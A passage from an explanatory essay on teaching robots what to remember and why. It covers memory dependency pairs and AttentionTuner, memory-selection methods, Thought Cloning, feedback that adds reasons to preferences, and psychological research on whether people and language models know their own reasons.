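Demonstrations in new places can reduce ordinary reward ambiguity, but they can't help here, since the robot already knows what the person would do everywhere. The robot instead needs an assumption about how people choose, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. The formulas with β include one, that people lean towards the option with the higher return. People routinely make such assumptions about each other and often agree about who is being irrational.

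Asking for reasons is appealing because the person at the door could say in one sentence whether they used the sign and whether they care which door is correct.

### Memory dependency pairs

Yue and colleagues propose asking about memory by having the person add memory dependency pairs after a demonstration. A pair (p, q) means that what was seen at time p was recalled for the decision at time q. Route B has six steps, so the robot has seven views of the corridor, counting the one at the start. The sign is in view 1 and the doors are in view 7, so the person adds the pair (1, 7). A decision that draws on several memories gets several pairs.

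Their method, AttentionTuner, uses the pairs to train a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. At each step, a Transformer computes attention weights that set how much each earlier observation contributes to the current decision. The pairs make up an expert attention matrix E, with a row for each decision and a column for each observation:

E(q, p) = 1 if the person marked the pair (p, q), and 0 otherwise

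If A is the network's own matrix of attention weights and n is the number of time steps, then

memory loss = −(1/n²) × Σ [E × log A + (1 − E) × log(1 − A)]

total loss = cloning loss + λ × memory loss

The sum runs over every entry in the matrix, and λ is 10. In the corridor, E has 49 entries, and only the one in row 7, column 1 is 1. If the network gives the sign a weight of 0.1 when the agent reaches the doors, that entry adds 0.47 to the total loss, compared with 0.02 at a weight of 0.9. The gaze losses are similar, but they guide the network to places in a picture instead of moments in the past. Yue and colleagues apply the memory loss to just one of the network's attention heads, so the others can still attend to memories that nobody marked.

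The pair doesn't include what the sign showed or what to do about it, so the network still has to learn from the demonstrated actions that a left-pointing sign means to take the left door.

Yue and colleagues compared AttentionTuner with an ordinary Transformer trained on the same demonstrations, in six simulated tasks that require memory:

| Task | What the agent has to remember | Success without pairs | Success with pairs |
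|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar Mayhem | Ten commands, which it carries out later | 20.8% | 99.8% |
| Mystery Path | Where an invisible path runs, after each return to the start | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| Searing Spotlights | Its starting position and every move since, once the lights dim | 62.2% | 64.2% |
| Hallway | An object in the first room, which marks the right hallway | 53.2% | 99.9% |
| Ordering | The order in which it first saw 18 objects | 59.4% | 99.9% |
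| Counting | Whether it has seen an object an odd or even number of times | 6.0% | 6.5% |

The differences on Searing Spotlights and Counting could easily be due to chance. In Searing Spotlights the agent needs every earlier step, so the pairs mark all of them and don't narrow down what to recall. In Counting, the pairs show which rooms to recall, but the agent still has to work out whether the total is odd or even, which may be why neither version learned the task.

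Hallway is nearly the corridor problem, and the ordinary Transformer averaged 53.2% on it. In Hallway, Mortar Mayhem and Ordering, this model did almost perfectly in some training runs and almost always failed in others. The demonstrations therefore contained enough information to learn what to remember, but the model learned it in every run only when it was also trained with the pairs.

In these experiments, a program that knew the rules of each task, not a person, produced both the demonstrations and the pairs. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025), a thesis that presents the same method, also relies on a program. Human annotators would make mistakes, and the method copes with some better than others. Yue and colleagues tested this by shifting the marked moments at random. In Mortar Mayhem, success stayed near 100% when the remembered moment was typically off by five steps. In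 Hallway, it fell to about 82% with typical errors of two. Inaccurate pairs can also be worse than none, since success in Hallway fell to around 20% when both moments in a pair were wrong by only a step or two, compared with 42% for runs without pairs in the same set of tests. A Hallway recording lasts 67 steps on average, and someone clicking through it could easily pick the neighbouring frame. For long recordings, Yue and colleagues suggest letting people link two events in words or by approximate times.

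### How much work the pairs save

Only some of the demonstrations need pairs. Annotating 10% of them in Mortar Mayhem, or 5% in Hallway, worked as well as annotating them all. Yue and colleagues also report that annotating 0.1% is enough to beat the ordinary Transformer. This may be true in Hallway, but in Mortar Mayhem the score was 23%, compared with 20.8% for the ordinary Transformer, and both scores varied too much between runs for the difference to be meaningful.

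People took part in one test, which measured how long it takes to record and annotate demonstrations. In Mortar Mayhem, ten demonstrations took 8 minutes 20 seconds to record and another 21 minutes 6 seconds to annotate. In Hallway, recording took 2 minutes 9 seconds and annotation took 5 minutes 59 seconds.

Yue and colleagues calculate from these times that annotating reduces human labour on Mortar Mayhem by a factor of 16, which is too high. The ordinary Transformer needed 16,000 demonstrations to match AttentionTuner, which used 4,000, of which 400 had pairs. Yue and colleagues divide 16,000 by 400 and conclude that annotating one demonstration is worth 40 additional ones. But AttentionTuner also needed its own 4,000 demonstrations, so the annotations replaced only 12,000, or 30 each. Recording 30 demonstrations takes 1,500 seconds and annotating one takes about 127, so the factor is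 about 12. In Hallway, the same correction means that annotating one demonstration is worth 20 additional ones instead of 40, and the factor falls from 14 to about 7.

Those factors compare an hour of annotating with the demonstrating it replaces. The saving on the whole job is smaller, because people still have to record the basic set of demonstrations:

| | Mortar Mayhem | Hallway |
|---|---|---|
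| Demonstrations only | 222 hours | 36 hours |
| With pairs: recording | 56 hours | 18 hours |
| With pairs: annotating | 14 hours | 2.5 hours |
| With pairs: total | 70 hours | 20 hours |

That is still about 69% less work in Mortar Mayhem and 43% less in Hallway. The estimates are based on ten timed recordings per task and on the assumption that people would place the pairs as accurately as the program did.

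### Letting the robot choose what to remember

Much recent work in robotics has the robot select its own memories, without human input. Giving a policy its whole history often fails. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang et al., 2026) traces the problem to the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations cover only a tiny share of them. Once the robot makes a mistake, its history no longer resembles any in the demonstrations, and the patterns it learned from them stop working.

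One obvious remedy is to train the network directly on what it needs to remember. In a test with a simulated robot that had to enter a seven-digit password, an added training loss taught the network to output how many buttons the robot had already pressed. The network's count became more accurate on new expert recordings, but in the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

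This is a reason for caution about memory dependency pairs, which also add a memory loss to training on expert recordings. Their loss only trains the network to attend to a particular past moment and leaves it to learn how to use the information there, whereas the other loss trains it to produce a fact about the past. AttentionTuner's agents also succeeded when acting on their own, not just on recordings. But they were tested in simple simulated worlds, mostly grids with three or four possible actions, so those results don't show that the pairs would help a robot arm that repeatedly drops objects.

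Sobol Mark and colleagues' own method needs only a short rule for each task, such as "keep the moments when a button is pressed". For the corridor, "keep the frame that shows the sign" would be enough. A vision-language model finds the frames that fit the rule, and the policy bases its decisions on those frames instead of the full history. A robot that misses three times with the spoon while adding sugar to coffee therefore ends up with the same memory as one that succeeds the first time. In real-world tests, the method raised success rates by as much as 70% over the best alternative. People also use the rule to specify what the robot should remember, but they write it once per task instead of marking hundreds of recordings.

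Other systems select memories without such a rule. In *Memory before Goal* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot tracks the objects in its task and keeps the frames in which something happens to them, which raised its success rate on real tasks from 36.7% to 88.3%. In *MemER* (2025), a high-level policy proposes frames to keep, but it can't yet discard any. *KeyMemVLA* (2026) lists other methods, which choose frames based on the robot's movements or its progress through the task, or train it to predict which moments to store. The policy in *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) also learns when to use its memory, because extra history often makes a robot worse at tasks that don't need any. The model in *Chronos* (2026) takes in all the available history and lets errors late in a task change how it represents the beginning.

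When success is easy to define, these results weaken the case for having people mark each memory by hand. Only the sign reliably identifies the correct door, so a robot that learns to keep useful frames should learn to keep the frame that shows it, though the robot still learns nothing about what the person had in mind.

### Other ways to give reasons

Yue and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, memory dependency pairs are the first way for people to convey how they use memory in a decision. The claim seems fair in the narrow sense that none of the six channels links an earlier moment to a later choice. But people can also describe a memory in words, and the method in Hu and Clune's *Thought Cloning* (2023) already allowed for such descriptions.

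In their method, a demonstration contains a thought at every time step as well as an observation and an action. One part of the agent learns to produce the thoughts, and another learns to act on them:

loss = −α × log P(thought) − log π(action | thought, observations)

The weight α is 2. The thought at each step depends on the instruction, the observations so far and all the earlier thoughts. If the person driving the corridor robot says "the sign points left" at the start and "left, because of the sign" at the doors, the robot can learn to make the same remarks. The first remark stays in its list of thoughts, so the robot can still use it after the sign is out of view.

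Hu and Clune tested training on recorded thoughts in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where the agent sees only a small area in front of it and must follow instructions with several parts. Agents trained on thoughts learned faster than agents trained by behaviour cloning and reached a higher success rate. Their lead grew in mazes harder than those used in training. A network of almost the same design did worse without the recorded thoughts, so the benefit didn't come from the network's size. When the researchers supplied correct thoughts, the agents succeeded nearly every time, even in the hardest mazes, so their remaining failures came mostly from wrong thoughts.

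But a program produced these thoughts, not people. It solved the mazes a million times, and fixed rules translated its internal plans into phrases such as "open red door to explore". The phrases described what to do next but not what to remember. Hu and Clune hope to use online videos of people talking while they play games, though they expect to have to filter out irrelevant speech, such as requests to subscribe.

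Early versions of the agent trained only on correct thoughts, so when they generated a wrong one they went back and forth between bad plans. The researchers fixed this by gradually replacing the recorded thoughts with the agent's own during training, much as DAgger exposes a robot to its own mistakes.

People can also give reasons for their preferences. *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) describes earlier work by Basu and colleagues (2018), who asked people to choose between two trajectories and name the features that influenced their choice. Naming features helped the learner, but the method works only when the reward is a weighted sum of features already on the learner's list. If the corridor robot's list contains only steps and wet tiles, a person can't give the sign as a reason.

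Karalus instead asks people to mark the time steps that mattered to their choice. The method uses gradients to measure how strongly the reward model's score depends on each step, and an added loss penalises the model when its score depends strongly on unmarked steps. In tests with three simulated walking robots, a program gave both the preferences and the marks. When the program answered perfectly, the marks clearly sped up learning for only one robot. When it imitated common human failings, they clearly helped in quite a few cases. The marks never changed the level the robots finally reached.

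These marks are close to memory dependency pairs, but they don't link the moments they identify. Someone comparing a crossing that ends at the left door with one that ends at the right door could mark both the sign and the doors. The reward model would still score each step separately and add up the scores. Unless the robot's state includes a record of the sign, the model can't represent the rule that the left door is good only when the sign points left.

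A spoken instruction can directly link the sign to the choice of door. "Take the door on the sign" covers days that nobody has demonstrated, as long as the robot can connect the words to what it sees and remember what it saw. The comments in Shankar and colleagues' study and the spoken lessons in loading an air fryer show that giving such instructions is practical. In both cases people mainly described what they wanted the robot to do, and explaining why would be a further step.

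For language models, developers can also have someone check each step of the written reasoning instead of only the final answer. Karalus mentions a related method from 2024 in which people mark passages of a text that are irrelevant or untrue. Suppose the corridor robot writes "The floor is dry, so I'll take the left door" on a day when left is correct. Someone rating only the crossing would approve it, but someone rating the reasoning would reject that sentence. Feedback on the reasoning can distinguish a robot that uses the sign from one that is right by luck, even when they behave identically. However, the person still doesn't state their own reasons.

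It also works only if the written reasons determine what the agent does. Hu and Clune built their agent so that its actions depend on its thoughts, and it almost always stated an action, such as opening a door, before taking it. In three tests, they declared certain actions unsafe and halted the agent whenever it thought of taking one, which prevented nearly all of the unsafe actions.

### Do people know their own reasons?

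Explanations are less useful if people get their own reasons wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that they often do. In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

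Another of their experiments is closer to the corridor because it involves a memory. Students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as which detergent came to mind. The word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave them as the reason for their answers. They said instead that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. If these students had been annotating memory dependency pairs, they would have left out the one linking the memorised words to their answer.

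People also credit things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When the experimenter casually set one swinging, most people soon thought of making a pendulum. Some had also seen another hint, which other tests had shown to be useless. Everyone in this group said the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord hadn't.

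Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. These explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, like the sign in the corridor. But because the sign is the obvious explanation, the person who took the left door out of habit would also name it, and the two people's annotations would be as identical as their demonstrations.

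Psychologists have disputed this account ever since. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that the reports were inaccurate because people were asked about things they had never paid attention to and had to guess. People who think aloud during a task report what is on their mind. Ericsson and Simon add that habits become automatic with practice and leave little to report. On their view, thinking aloud could distinguish the two people in the corridor, since one would mention the sign and the other would have little to say.

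The timing of the question therefore matters. Yue and colleagues' interface shows people a finished demonstration and asks them to click on the two moments, which encourages the kind of after-the-fact reconstruction that both sides of this debate distrust. Thoughts spoken during the task are better evidence, although people who make videos are also performing for an audience.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the stocking study for a different reason, arguing that it tested whether people know what caused their decision process, not whether they can observe the process itself. Deliberately recalling a sign is part of the process, while the unnoticed effect of "ocean" and "moon" is a cause of it. If that distinction holds, people may be able to mark what they deliberately recalled accurately and still miss the unnoticed causes.

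Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call Nisbett and Wilson's paper perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but they could find no research programme that had continued its work. Newer experiments have had more mixed results.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can report their reasons. In three of its studies, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes listed for each option. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, these reports correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights that best explained the choices of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Other people, who saw all of someone's choices and were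 paid for accuracy, estimated the weights less well, so the choosers seem to have known something that an onlooker couldn't infer. The choosers were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had used a shortcut.

This is encouraging for reward learning because the reported weights are the same kind of quantity as the penalties for steps and wet tiles. Someone who says "a wet tile is about as bad as three steps" directly gives a ratio that error-free comparisons of the corridor routes could only place between two and six. But Morris and colleagues listed the attributes for people, so nobody had to notice that something like the position of the stockings might matter. Their studies also didn't ask about memories of earlier events.

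*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found much worse self-knowledge in a task that developers use to train language models. Fifty people chose the better of two replies and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the page where they wrote the explanation presented the rejected reply as their choice. People noticed only 9% of these swaps. Some then praised details found only in the rejected reply. One person had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate.

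These were single judgements of unfamiliar text, whereas Morris and colleagues' participants made many choices about things they had opinions on. The explanation page also hid the reply that people had actually chosen, so showing both replies there might prevent some of the errors. Wu suggests asking people to state their criteria before they choose.

Using language models as judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. With its reasoning present, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted only 1.5% of the false statements, apparently because it was checking them against its own text. It accepted 51.7% when its first answer contained only the choice.

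How much such errors matter depends on what the explanation is for. Yue and colleagues define a memory dependency pair both as something the person recalled and as something the agent should recall. If the robot only needs to know what it should remember, the pair only has to be right about the task. Someone who goes left by habit but marks the sign misreports their own thinking, but still correctly shows the robot what to remember. The program's pairs could only show what the agent should recall, since the program had no memories of its own to report.

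The true reason matters more when the robot is trying to learn what the person wants. Suppose someone prefers route B because route A goes through water and they don't want wet tracks on the floor, but they tell the robot that water could damage it. If they later fit waterproof wheels, a robot that learned the stated reason could choose route A and leave the tracks they wanted to avoid.

Nisbett and Wilson found people's mistakes about their own reasons by changing one thing and seeing whether the choices changed. The same test would work in the corridor. If somebody turns the sign to the right and the person still goes left, the person wasn't using the sign, even if they said they were. But the test can't show whether they went left by mistake or because they like the left door. The robot could ask them, but it would then have to decide whether to believe the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann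 point out that even the order of the questions can change people's judgements of their own values and rationality.
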